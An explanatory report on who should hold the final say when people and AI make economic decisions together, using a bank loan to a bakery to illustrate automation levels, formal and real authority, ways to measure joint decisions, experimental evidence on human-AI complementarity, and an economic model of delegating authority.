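# Who Should Have the Final Say When People and AI Make Economic Decisions Together

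## What does it mean to have the final say in a decision shared with an AI?

The final say in a decision is the right to make the choice that takes effect. Banks, employers, retailers and consumers now make many economic choices jointly with artificial intelligence (AI). A computer system estimates whether a borrower will repay, ranks job applicants, proposes a price or places an order, and a person may approve the result, change it or not be involved at all. Economists have long studied how organisations divide the final say between superiors and subordinates, and engineers have studied how to divide control between operators and machines. Research on joint decisions with AI draws on both. Such decisions are already common in lending. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 54% of the financial firms it surveyed were at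 least piloting AI in credit risk modelling.

### One loan application, five arrangements

Suppose a bakery asks its bank for £40,000 to buy a second oven. The bank's AI has the bakery's accounts, its payment history and the records of thousands of earlier loans, and it estimates a 12% chance that the bakery will default (fail to repay). A loan officer has visited the shop and knows that roadworks outside the door caused last summer's poor sales, which the application form has no field for. The bank could handle this request in at least five ways.

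In the most familiar arrangement, the AI recommends and a person decides. The AI first shows the officer the recommendation "decline", with a risk score and a few reasons. Nothing takes effect until the officer acts, so the officer can stop a refusal as easily as a loan. The officer sees the recommendation, the evidence on the screen, and the roadworks, which the AI has no record of unless somebody types them in. If the officer lends anyway, the decision is an override, which means a person's final decision that differs from the AI's recommendation.

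The bank can also reverse the order, so that the person proposes and the AI criticises. The officer reads the file without a score and writes "lend, the dip was temporary". The AI then points out that the bakery had also missed two supplier payments in the spring, before the roadworks began. The officer can revise the proposal or leave it alone, and so still has the final say, but has formed a view before seeing the AI's. *Choose Your Agent*, a bargaining experiment by Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), calls an AI in this position a coach, and one that makes the opening suggestion an adviser.

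Under a veto arrangement, the AI decides unless a person objects. In the bakery's case, it declines the loan, and the refusal goes out at five o'clock unless the officer stops it. The officer sees a queue of pending decisions and will probably open only a few. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, analysed a similar arrangement called contingent delegation, in which a subordinate starts work without prior approval and the superior may evaluate it later and shut it down. Since stopping work already under way is expensive, the superior intervenes only when the loss from leaving it alone is large, and smaller mistakes stand. Vetoing the refusal before five o'clock is easy by comparison, but reversing it is harder once the letter has gone out and the bakery has signed with a lender that charges more.

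The fourth possibility is selective automation, in which the AI decides some cases alone and sends the rest to a person. The bank might let the AI approve every application with a default risk below 5%, decline every one above 30%, and send those in between to the officer. The bakery's risk is 12%, so its application goes to the officer, who sees the file and can decide either way. If the risk had been 31%, the AI would have declined the application, and nobody who knew about the roadworks would have seen it. Whoever chose the cut-offs therefore has much of the power to stop a decision.

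Finally, the AI may make the whole decision. The bakery's owner fills in a web form, the AI refuses the loan, and no one at the bank can stop the refusal before it takes effect. Managers see totals, such as monthly default rates, and can retrain the model or switch it off, so they still control how loans are decided in general, but not the decision on any one application.

### Levels of automation

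In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out levels of automation that are best known as a ten-step scale. The levels range from a person doing everything to a computer acting alone and ignoring the person. At levels in between, the computer suggests one option, acts once the person approves, or allows the person a limited time to veto before acting.

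A single ladder represents automation as one quantity, but banks rarely automate every part of a loan decision to the same degree. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Software might collect the bakery's accounts, compute the risk and transfer the money, leaving a person only to choose whether to approve the loan. That person would have the final say even though almost everything else was automated.

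A newer scale covers AI agents, which are software that takes actions as well as producing text. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and can take over any task, whereas a consultant gives feedback and may have no way to take over directly. Their main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job.

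British finance seems to be a case of capable AI systems being given little autonomy. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey in a series that the Bank runs with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times, 80% of responding firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within the next year. The sample is small, with about 100 firms reporting on themselves, and we can't tell from the figures whether firms hold back from caution or because the agents are not yet good enough. An earlier round, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), counted uses of AI instead of firms. It found that 55% of uses involved some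 degree of automated decision-making. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning that the AI made a range of decisions alone and people oversaw the critical or ambiguous ones, which is roughly selective automation. Only 2% of uses were fully autonomous. The two 2% figures measure different things, so they are not evidence that autonomy stayed the same between the surveys.

### Predictions, recommendations and what the person knows

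The 12% on the bakery's file is a prediction, an estimate of how likely the bakery is to default. "Decline" is a recommendation, which also requires a judgement about what each outcome is worth. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank £4,000 and a default costs it £36,000. Lending then pays only if the chance of default is below 10% (4,000 divided by 40,000), so the AI should recommend refusal. If the bank could seize equipment and limit its loss to £20,000, the break-even point would rise to about 17%, and the same 12% would support a recommendation to lend. A person who receives only the recommendation cannot tell which costs the AI assumed.

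An AI's default predictions are calibrated if, for example, 12 of every 100 applicants it scores at 12% do default. A model that gave every applicant the bank's average default rate would be calibrated but wouldn't help the bank choose among them. A person's knowledge can also improve on a calibrated prediction. Suppose the AI scores 100 applicants at 12%, and the loan officer knows which 50 of them had a temporary setback like the roadworks. If two of those 50 default and ten of the others do, the AI's figure is right for the whole group, but the risk is 4% for the first 50 and 20% for the rest. If the bank's break-even point is a 10% risk of default, it should lend to the first 50, whom it would have refused based on the AI's score alone.

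The officer here has private information, meaning facts that the officer knows and the AI does not. Lenders call such facts soft information when they are hard to record as data. Aghion and Tirole use the word a little differently. They call information hard if the other party can verify it without effort or expense, and soft if it can only be passed on as a suggestion. A letter from the council could make the information about the roadworks hard in their sense. The officer's impression that the owner is honest probably could not be made hard, and it may also be wrong, so private information can improve decisions but is not guaranteed to.

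### Formal and real authority

So far, the final say has meant a right to decide. Aghion and Tirole call this right formal authority and distinguish it from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Their central point is that someone can have one without the other. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a board they barely control, and the board may approve whatever the top executives propose.

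Under ordinary office conditions, the officer in the first arrangement, who must approve every loan, might have sixty files a day and eight minutes for each. For the bakery, the AI ranks "decline" above "lend £15,000" and leaves out a more suitable option, a full loan with smaller repayments in the first summer. Its summary reports the fall in summer sales but omits the monthly figures showing that sales recovered by October. The AI also selects "decline" by default, and the officer must justify any other answer in writing. The officer signs all sixty decisions and changes one. Formally, the officer consented to every decision, but the AI's design determined most of what the officer could consent to.

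This can happen even if the officer isn't lazy. In Aghion and Tirole's account, a superior who knows little about the alternatives does best to rubber-stamp the proposal, because choosing another option could lead to something worse. Overload and urgency make that ignorance more likely. They give the example of an outside thesis examiner who waits until the document arrives and by then can do little except accept it. The subordinate in their account has private interests, such as an easier project or a better career. An AI may have none, but the argument still applies because it requires only a difference between what the proposal aims at and what the superior wants. For example, a model built to avoid defaults will reject some loans that a profit-seeking bank should make. Formal models, such as the one by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues that Miller (2020) describes, address how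 the right to decide affects a person's willingness to get informed.

The company executive Tony Bader applies the distinction to AI in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), using a credit officer, a recruiter and a procurement director as examples. Bader argues that a signature shows who is accountable but not who shaped the choice. The article is an opinion piece and does not measure how often the problem occurs. A low rate of overrides would be weak evidence of it, because a well-informed officer who agreed with a good model would also sign nearly everything. Measuring the problem requires looking at what the person was able to do. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) is about research teams, but its test also fits a bank. Under that test, approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask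 for further checks, and override or escalate the decision. The paper also treats authority as specific to each action, so the rights to propose, approve and stop may belong to different parties, and a critic who finds a flaw may have no power to halt the work.

Real authority can even lie outside the organisation. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) examines general-purpose language models rented from outside vendors. The vendor trains the model towards values such as safety and honesty, the firm writes the instructions, and the employee asks the questions. Neither the firm nor the employee can undo the vendor's training. Park gave models 20 two-option business scenarios and tested whether a change of circumstances could reverse their recommendations. Comparing versions of Meta's Llama from before and after this training, Park found the trained version much less able to shift, and leading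 commercial models were about as rigid or more so. By Park's calculation, reversing a recommendation that the model gives 99% of the time takes about three times as large a change in its behaviour as reversing one that it gives 90% of the time. These were constructed scenarios, and a bank that trains its own credit model avoids the problem. However, many firms do not build their own models. In the British survey, as 凤凰网 relays it, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and only 24% of firms reported a deep understanding of such systems.

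### Decisions about other people and decisions for a user

The bakery's owner has had no part in any of this, though the decision is about their business. When an organisation decides on credit or hiring, the person with the final say works for the organisation, but much of the harm from a wrong refusal falls on someone outside it. The applicant cannot overturn the refusal, and the bank may not notice its mistake, because a loan it never made produces no repayment record.

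When a user delegates buying or bargaining to an AI, the AI can act without approval of each action, and the user bears the loss if it chooses badly. Approval protects the user's own money and tastes, so the user may reasonably give it up, whereas a bank could not give it up on a loan applicant's behalf. Delegation still affects other people. In the game that Zhu and colleagues ran, three players trade coloured chips whose value to each player is private, and an AI delegate can make the offers. No trade happens unless another player accepts, and every offer reveals something about what its maker wants. The other player's interests are opposed to the user's, but that player can refuse the trade. A refused borrower has no such protection, so an arrangement that serves the decision-maker well may be harder to defend in lending than in shopping.

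This raises three questions. Which arrangement gives better outcomes, and for whom? When does the answer change, given that the officer's knowledge of the roadworks helps only if there is time and reason to use it? And who has to explain the decision and bear its consequences? Regulators and industry disagree about who should be accountable. In the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 38% of regulators put primary responsibility on the regulated financial institution, but only 18% of financial firms and 16% of AI vendors did. Firms and vendors most often preferred to settle responsibility case by case, while some laws try to settle it in advance by requiring a human decision-maker.

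## How can you tell whether a joint decision was a good one?

A bank has to decide how to measure success before it can choose between these arrangements. It could count correct decisions, add up the money gained and lost, or compare the joint result with what the person or the AI would have achieved alone. It could also consider the cost of the person's time, the treatment of different groups, and whether applicants can understand and challenge a refusal. The best arrangement by one criterion is often not the best by another.

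### Accuracy, money and time

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, and 100 of them would default. A default costs the bank 10 units of money, and refusing an applicant who would have repaid costs it 1. The bank compares an AI deciding alone, a loan officer deciding alone, and the officer deciding with the AI's recommendation.

| | AI alone | Officer alone | Officer with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulters approved | 60 | 50 | 30 |
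| Good borrowers refused | 40 | 150 | 120 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Loss from errors | 640 | 650 | 420 |
| Loss including review at 0.3 per file | 640 | 950 | 720 |

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right. The AI does best on this measure, with 100 errors in 1,000 decisions. However, accuracy gives every error the same weight, and it can be high simply because the costly outcome is rare. A bank that approved all 1,000 applicants without reviewing them would also be 90% accurate, and it would lose 1,000.

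If the bank counts money lost instead, the officer with the AI comes first, losing 420 while the AI alone loses 640. Compared with the AI alone, the pair approves 30 fewer defaulters but refuses 80 more good borrowers, so it loses less only if a default costs the bank more than about 2.7 times as much as a lost borrower. These totals count only the bank's losses, not those of refused applicants.

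Two further criteria compare the pair with its members. The first, augmentation, means that the person with the AI does better than the person alone. The pair in the example achieves it whatever each kind of error costs, because it makes fewer errors of both kinds than the officer. If the law or the bank's policy requires a person to decide, augmentation is the relevant test of whether to give that person an AI. It can mislead a bank that is free to automate, because an AI that improves a poor officer's decisions can do even better alone.

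Complementarity is the stricter test, which requires the person and the AI together to do better than either does alone. The pair fails it on accuracy (85% against 90%) but passes it on cost (420 against 640), so a claim of complementarity means little unless it names the measure. A pair that fails the test may still be a good choice, since the better performer alone may be an AI that the bank cannot lawfully or safely leave unsupervised.

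Neither comparison includes the cost of the officer's time, which, considered alone, always favours removing the officer. If reading a file costs 0.3, reviewing all 1,000 adds 300, and the AI alone is cheapest again. The pair's advantage before review costs is 220, so it keeps a lead only if review costs less than 0.22 per file. A clearer summary that cut the cost to 0.2 would bring the pair's total to 620, below the AI's.

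Human review is valuable only if it might change the decision. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, prove that the value of consulting a person equals the expected loss from sticking with the AI's choice after learning what the person knows. Among the 100 applicants scored at 12% in the previous section, the officer could pick out 50 safer ones whom the bank would otherwise have refused. On the figures used there, lending to those 50 earns the bank £120,000. But if collateral limited the loss on a default to £12,000, the break-even risk would be 25%. Even the riskier 50, at 20%, would then be worth lending to, so the bank would lend to all 100 with or without the officer. The officer's knowledge would be worth nothing, even though the officer knew as much as before. Shah and colleagues warn that a firm which sends people the cases they know most about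 may waste their time on decisions that won't change.

### Fairness and the chance to object

The totals in the table don't show who bears the errors. Suppose 300 of the 900 good borrowers live in one district, and 80 of the pair's 120 wrongful refusals fall on them. A good borrower then has a 27% chance of refusal in that district and a 7% chance elsewhere. Comparing error rates between groups shows this difference, but the gap can mislead on its own. The bank could close it by refusing another 120 good borrowers elsewhere, which would help nobody. Equal approval rates and equal error rates are also different goals, and if default rates differ between groups, a bank that meets one will usually miss the other.

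The last criterion is whether the bank can explain a decision and the applicant can contest it. If the bank tells the bakery's owner that summer sales fell too far, the owner can reply with the council's letter about the roadworks, but an owner told only that the score was too low has nothing to answer. Explanations matter more when nobody will ever learn the right answer, as with many management decisions. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) evaluates an AI's decisions partly by whether they meet several constraints at once and how well the AI justifies them. However, a good argument can support a bad decision, and language models produce good arguments easily. Counting successful appeals misses applicants who have a strong case but never appeal.

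### The outcomes nobody sees

To fill in the table, someone has to know which of the refused applicants would have repaid, and a real bank doesn't. When the officer and the AI work together, the bank makes 810 loans and sees 30 of them default. It refuses the other 190 applicants and can't find out that 120 of them would have repaid. The decision determines which outcomes anyone observes, which statisticians call the selective labels problem.

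The bank can still calculate the default rate on the loans it made, which is 6.5% for the AI, 6.3% for the officer and 3.7% for the pair. But a low default rate may only mean the bank is too cautious. A lender that approved only its ten safest applicants would have a very low default rate but do little business. Testing a new AI on old loans has the same problem, because the records cover only people whom earlier officers approved.

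One remedy is to show the AI's recommendation on some files and hide it on others, at random. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, worked out what such an experiment can reveal. Suppose a bank randomly splits 2,000 applicants into two groups of 1,000, and officers see the recommendation only for the second group. In the first group they make 800 loans, of which 750 are repaid and 50 default. In the second they make 810, of which 780 are repaid and 30 default. Because the split was random, both groups should contain about the same number of good borrowers. If officers approved 30 more of them in the second group, they must also have refused 30 fewer. The bank still doesn't know how many good borrowers it refused in either group, but it knows the difference, and the difference is enough to compare the two arrangements:

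change in loss = 10 × (30 − 50) − 1 × (780 − 750) = −230

This matches the gap between 650 and 420 in the table. The bank can repeat the calculation with other prices to see when its conclusion would change.

The method can't measure the AI alone as precisely, because nobody sees whether an applicant the officer refused but the AI would have approved would have defaulted. If there were 130 such applicants, anywhere from none to all of them might have defaulted. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate the best and worst cases, and the range between them is narrow when people and the AI mostly agree.

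Besides random assignment, two other conditions must hold. First, the recommendation must affect the outcome only through the decision. Telling a borrower that the AI predicts a default may change how hard that borrower tries to repay. If an officer responds to a poor score by approving a smaller loan, the loans being compared are no longer the same. Second, the recommendation on one file must not affect decisions on other files. It could do so if officers learn from the AI's scores and apply what they learn to files where the score is hidden.

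The researchers also applied the method outside finance, to 1,891 first-arrest cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges decided whether to require cash bail, and in a random selection of cases they saw a recommendation from a risk score based on criminal history and age. Showing the recommendation did not significantly change the judges' error rate. The score alone did worse than the judges, mainly because following it would have meant requiring cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. In an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) also split the results by race and sex and found no significant change in any group. The data are interim and the score is a simple points formula, so the results are weak evidence about modern AI in banks. They do show that a firm can run the test even where a person must always decide.

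Simple before-and-after comparisons are much less reliable. In their *Supporting Information*, Ben-Michael and colleagues list four earlier studies of places that adopted the same score. Two found that judges released more people without bail and that missed court dates did not change. The third found that missed court dates fell from 30% to 24%, and the fourth found that they eventually rose. Other reforms often began at the same time, so nobody can say how much of any change the score caused.

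A firm that cannot run an experiment may be able to compare loan officers instead, if chance determines which officer gets which file. Suppose a lenient officer approves 900 of 1,000 applicants and 80 default, while a strict officer with a similar set of files approves 800 and 50 default. If the lenient officer would also approve everyone the strict one approves, the extra 100 loans include 30 defaults. At the prices above, lending pays only if the risk of default is below about 9%, so the strict officer was right to refuse that group. The firm still can't tell whether applicants both officers would refuse would have repaid.

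This method requires files to reach officers more or less at random. It also usually relies on monotonicity, the assumption that a strict officer never approves someone a lenient officer would refuse. Monotonicity is doubtful when officers have private information. An officer who knows bakeries and one who knows garages may disagree about which applicants are safe as well as how much risk to accept, and those differences are the main reason to involve people.

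### Good decisions, good outcomes and agreement

Even a complete record of outcomes would not settle whether any one decision was good. If a lender's break-even risk is 10%, a loan with a 4% risk of default is a sound decision even though one in 25 such loans goes wrong, and a loan with a 20% risk is a bad one even though four in five are repaid. Careless lenders can also look skilful for years during a boom. A fair judgement depends on what the decision-maker could have known at the time, and on comparing many decisions with the alternatives for similar cases.

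The rate of agreement with the AI is easier to collect, but it doesn't measure the quality of decisions or their outcomes. In the example, an officer who approves every recommendation has 100% agreement and loses 640, plus 300 for the time spent reading. If two officers each override the AI on 50 files, both agree with it 95% of the time. But if one corrects 40 of its errors and introduces 10 new ones, while the other corrects 10 and introduces 40, the first ends up with 70 errors and the second with 130. In Dane County, showing judges the recommendation raised their agreement with it from 69.9% to 75.5%, but their decisions got no more accurate.

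Many researchers instead study reliance, or how far people follow the AI when they would otherwise have decided differently. Measuring it requires a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice, so recent experiments usually record an initial decision, according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance. Researchers agree less on labels. Switching from a wrong initial answer to the AI's correct one can count as "appropriate reliance" or "beneficial over-reliance", depending on which of the schemes compared in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) is used.

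The most common scheme classifies following wrong AI advice as over-reliance and rejecting right advice as under-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this judges people by information they didn't have. The scheme can also lead to contradictory conclusions. When a person with an AI does worse than the AI alone, that suggests the person should have followed it more. Yet researchers who count errors in such experiments often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests the person should have followed it less.

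Their alternative is to compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it as well as possible. In the example, the baseline is 640, the smaller of the losses the officer and the AI would each incur alone. Suppose the ideal decision-maker, seeing each file and both recommendations, could have cut the loss to 240. Cooperation could then have saved at most 400. The actual pair lost 420, so it saved 220, or 55% of what was possible.

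Guo and colleagues then divide the missing 180 into two parts. Suppose the officer sided with the AI in 40% of disagreements, and the ideal decision-maker would have lost 280 if forced to side with it equally often. The officer's reliance loss is 40 (280 minus 240), which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. The other 140 (420 minus 280) is discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong files. Training this officer to trust the AI more would address only the reliance loss. To recover the rest, the officer needs help recognising which recommendations are likely to be wrong.

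This distinction changed how Guo and colleagues interpreted the published experiments they re-analysed. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow it too often, but that reduced their performance only slightly, and most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions, so the experiment had little chance of showing complementarity.

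*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures how much an ideal decision-maker would gain by adding the AI's predictions to people's decisions, or people's decisions to the AI's predictions. A bank could use the second measure to check whether its officers know anything useful that the AI doesn't. However, the ideal decision-maker is a demanding standard, and researchers can model only the information they have recorded. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) acknowledges both limits. These comparisons also require the correct answers, so they don't by themselves solve the problem of missing outcomes.

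Real people can do worse with good advice than without it. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) define the effect of advice as the value of what it adds to the person's own information, minus the loss from using it badly. If the loss is larger, the AI makes decisions worse. This can happen through double counting. An officer worried by the bakery's summer sales may treat the AI's poor score as a second warning, even though it reflects the same sales figures.

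### What the experiments have found

The best-known summary of the evidence is by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*. They found 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. These experiments gave 370 comparisons. To combine results from tasks as different as spotting fake reviews and diagnosing disease, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely scores vary, with a correction for small samples.

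On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, a medium to large effect) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In this report's terms, the experiments found augmentation but not complementarity.

The average combines gains and losses. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments with the same design, people classified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI again scored 73%, and together they scored 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. When the task was to choose between fixed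 options, as in lending, the two together did worse than the better of them alone (g = −0.27). When it was to create something, such as a text or an image, they did better, but the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference.

These results cover only the arrangements researchers tested. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of them, and only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Many experiments measured only accuracy, which in the loan example would not have shown the pair's financial advantage. Vaccaro and colleagues call for measures that include time, money and the consequences of different errors. They note that a person who prevents a few disastrous mistakes may be worth having even if the AI is more accurate on average.

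*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same team, repeats the exercise for generative AI, which produces text and other content. AI agents search for new studies, extract the results and update the averages. By October 2026 the analysis covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. The shortfall is based on only 171 comparisons, because most studies never tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. Results were better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task. Unlike in the first review, gains over people working alone were larger when the AI gave explanations. Both findings are correlations across very different studies, so they don't show that dividing up a task or adding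 explanations would improve results.

Complementarity may be rare partly because people and AI make the same mistakes. If the 50 defaulters the officer approved were all among the 60 the AI approved, no way of choosing between their answers could reduce the number below 50. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that the errors of people and language models are positively correlated. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) finds that on most of the test sets it examined, the AI was right and the person wrong far more often than the reverse. People could still correct some of the AI's errors, but someone would have to identify those few cases in advance. Most of these test sets covered reading, reasoning and knowledge, where people have no private information like what the officer learned by visiting the bakery, so people may have more to add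 in lending.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) is the main challenge to the pessimistic reading. It re-examines the 74 papers in the first review and finds that the typical experiment gave people a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included feedback, so people in the other experiments had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. When people received explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people received both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but its uncertainty range included zero. No experiment randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the comparison can't show that feedback caused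 the difference.

If Berger and colleagues are right, short experiments underestimate what experienced staff can achieve with an AI. Experience would help most in work where results arrive quickly, such as setting prices in a shop. A loan officer may wait years to learn that approving a loan was a mistake, and will almost never learn that refusing one was.

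## Why might a firm leave the final say with a person even when the AI predicts well?

The loan officer in the examples so far already knew about the roadworks outside the bakery. But someone had to visit the shop to find that out, and an officer who expects the AI to decide has less reason to go. A firm may therefore leave the final say with an employee so that they keep looking for information, even if the AI would usually choose better. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) makes this argument with a short formal model. It adapts Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a superior has to work to learn about the options. In the new version, the firm has an AI that learns about them without extra effort, and only the employee has to work to learn.

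### Projects, effort and the order of moves

Suppose the bank could offer the bakery several loan packages that look alike until someone investigates. One earns the bank the most. Another suits the officer best, perhaps because it takes less work to manage. At least one would be so damaging that the bank and the officer would both rather make no loan than pick a package without investigating.

| Choice | Bank's payoff | Officer's payoff |
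|---|---|---|
| Bank's favourite | B | βb |
| Officer's favourite | αB | b |
| Damaging package | large loss | large loss |
| No loan | 0 | 0 |

Alpha (α) and beta (β) measure how well the bank's and the officer's interests match. Alpha is the bank's payoff from the officer's favourite package, as a share of the bank's best payoff. Beta is the officer's payoff from the bank's favourite package, as a share of the officer's best payoff. Both lie between 0 and 1, and if both equal 1, the bank and the officer want the same thing.

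With probability E, the AI learns all the payoffs and picks or recommends the bank's favourite. Otherwise it learns nothing and recommends nothing. The officer chooses an effort level e, which is also the officer's probability of learning the payoffs. The cost of effort, g(e), rises more and more steeply.

The bank first gives the final say to either the officer or the AI. The officer then decides how hard to work. The one without the final say reports what it has learned, and may withhold facts but cannot invent them. The one with the final say then chooses a package.

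If the officer has the final say, an officer who learns the payoffs picks the package that suits the officer. An officer who learns nothing accepts the AI's recommendation, if there is one. The expected payoffs are:

bank: eαB + (1 − e)EB

officer: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e)

If the AI has the final say, the bank gets its favourite package whenever the AI learns the payoffs. The officer's findings count only when the AI has learned nothing, and the officer then reports only the package that suits the officer. The expected payoffs become:

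bank: EB + (1 − E)eαB

officer: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

The officer works up to the point where a little more effort costs as much as it brings in. Writing g′(e) for the cost of that extra effort, the two effort conditions are:

officer has the final say: g′(e) = (1 − Eβ)b

AI has the final say: g′(e) = (1 − E)b

An officer who has the final say and learns the payoffs gets b, rather than the Eβb that following the AI's recommendation would yield on average. Without the final say, the officer's knowledge is useful only when the AI fails, which happens in a share 1 − E of cases. Since β is at most 1, the reward for effort is at least as large when the officer decides. A better AI (a higher E) reduces effort under both arrangements, because the officer's findings are less likely to matter when the AI decides, and the officer has a better recommendation to fall back on when the officer decides.

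### A worked example

Suppose α is 0.8, β is 0.5, B and b are both 1, and the cost of effort is e²/2. The marginal cost of effort is then e, so the officer's effort is 1 − 0.5E with the final say and 1 − E without it, where E is the probability that the AI learns the payoffs. If E is 0.6, the officer's effort is 0.7 with the final say and 0.4 without it. The bank's expected profit is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.740 when the officer has the final say and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.728 when the AI has it.

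| E | Effort, officer decides | Profit, officer decides | Effort, AI decides | Profit, AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | 0.800 | 1.00 | 0.800 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.720 | 0.60 | 0.688 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.740 | 0.40 | 0.728 |
| 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.765 | 0.30 | 0.772 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.781 | 0.25 | 0.800 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.845 | 0.10 | 0.908 |

The bank should give the AI the final say once E passes two-thirds. Until then, the extra effort an officer makes when in charge is worth more than the AI's better choices. But the bank earns 0.80 with no AI, and no arrangement with an AI beats that until E passes 0.75, because the useful work the AI discourages outweighs the work it replaces.

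That second result depends on effort responding strongly to the AI. It also assumes that an officer without the AI always learns the payoffs, which is unrealistic for most loan officers. If effort costs twice as much (e² instead of e²/2), the officer working alone learns the payoffs only half the time and the bank earns 0.40. Every improvement in the AI then raises profit. At E = 0.6, for example, the bank earns 0.670 with the officer in charge and 0.664 with the AI in charge. The bank still does better with the officer in charge until E reaches two-thirds, because the higher cost halves effort under both arrangements and leaves the ratio between the two effort levels unchanged. In this model, the case for leaving the final say with a person therefore depends less on the cost of effort than the case against having the AI does.

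The answer still depends on how far the bank and the officer agree. If α falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the AI should take over once E passes 0.25. If α is two-thirds or lower, the AI should always have the final say, because it isn't worth motivating an officer to find packages that are bad for the bank. There is also no reason to give the officer the final say if β equals 1, since an officer who likes the bank's favourite package as much as their own works equally hard whoever decides.

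### Four kinds of AI, two of them worse on purpose

Athey and colleagues use the model to sort AI systems by who should have the final say and whether the firm benefits from a better system. A replacement AI is accurate and unbiased enough to have the final say, and the firm wants it to improve until it needs no human help. An augmentation AI is weaker and works with an employee whose goals are close to the firm's and whose effort hardly depends on the AI. The employee keeps the final say, and improving the AI raises profit.

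An unreliable AI has the final say but learns the payoffs less often than the technology would allow. The firm limits the AI's performance so that employees keep investigating the cases it cannot handle. This is supposed to suit firms whose employees are too poorly aligned to have the final say, but whose effort is still useful and responds strongly to incentives. The worked example does not produce such an AI, because profit first falls and then rises as E increases. The bank therefore does best with either no AI or the best one available. A deliberately limited AI would be the best choice only with a different pattern of effort costs.

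With an antagonistic AI, the employee has the final say and the firm biases the AI towards options that the employee dislikes. Suppose E is 0.4 and half of the AI's recommendations are for a package worth 0.8 to the bank and nothing to the officer. The officer now has more to lose by relying on the AI, so effort rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and the bank's profit rises from 0.720 to 0.756. The bank would still earn more with no AI (0.80), and if the officer's cost of effort were twice as high, the bias would slightly reduce profit. The bias doesn't raise effort when the AI has the final say, because the officer's work then matters only when the AI has no recommendation.

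In Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*, Athey describes the framework as a way to organise thinking about AI in firms, so neither type is probably meant as a product plan. Her main point is that being in charge motivates people to pay attention. This works only if the employee has real as well as formal authority.

### The recruiter experiment

The best-known evidence on effort comes from hiring. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters from an online freelancing platform and gave each of them 44 job applications for a software engineering post. The recruiters had to choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested adults' skills, so Dell'Acqua knew how good each candidate was. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus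 up to $20 for accuracy.

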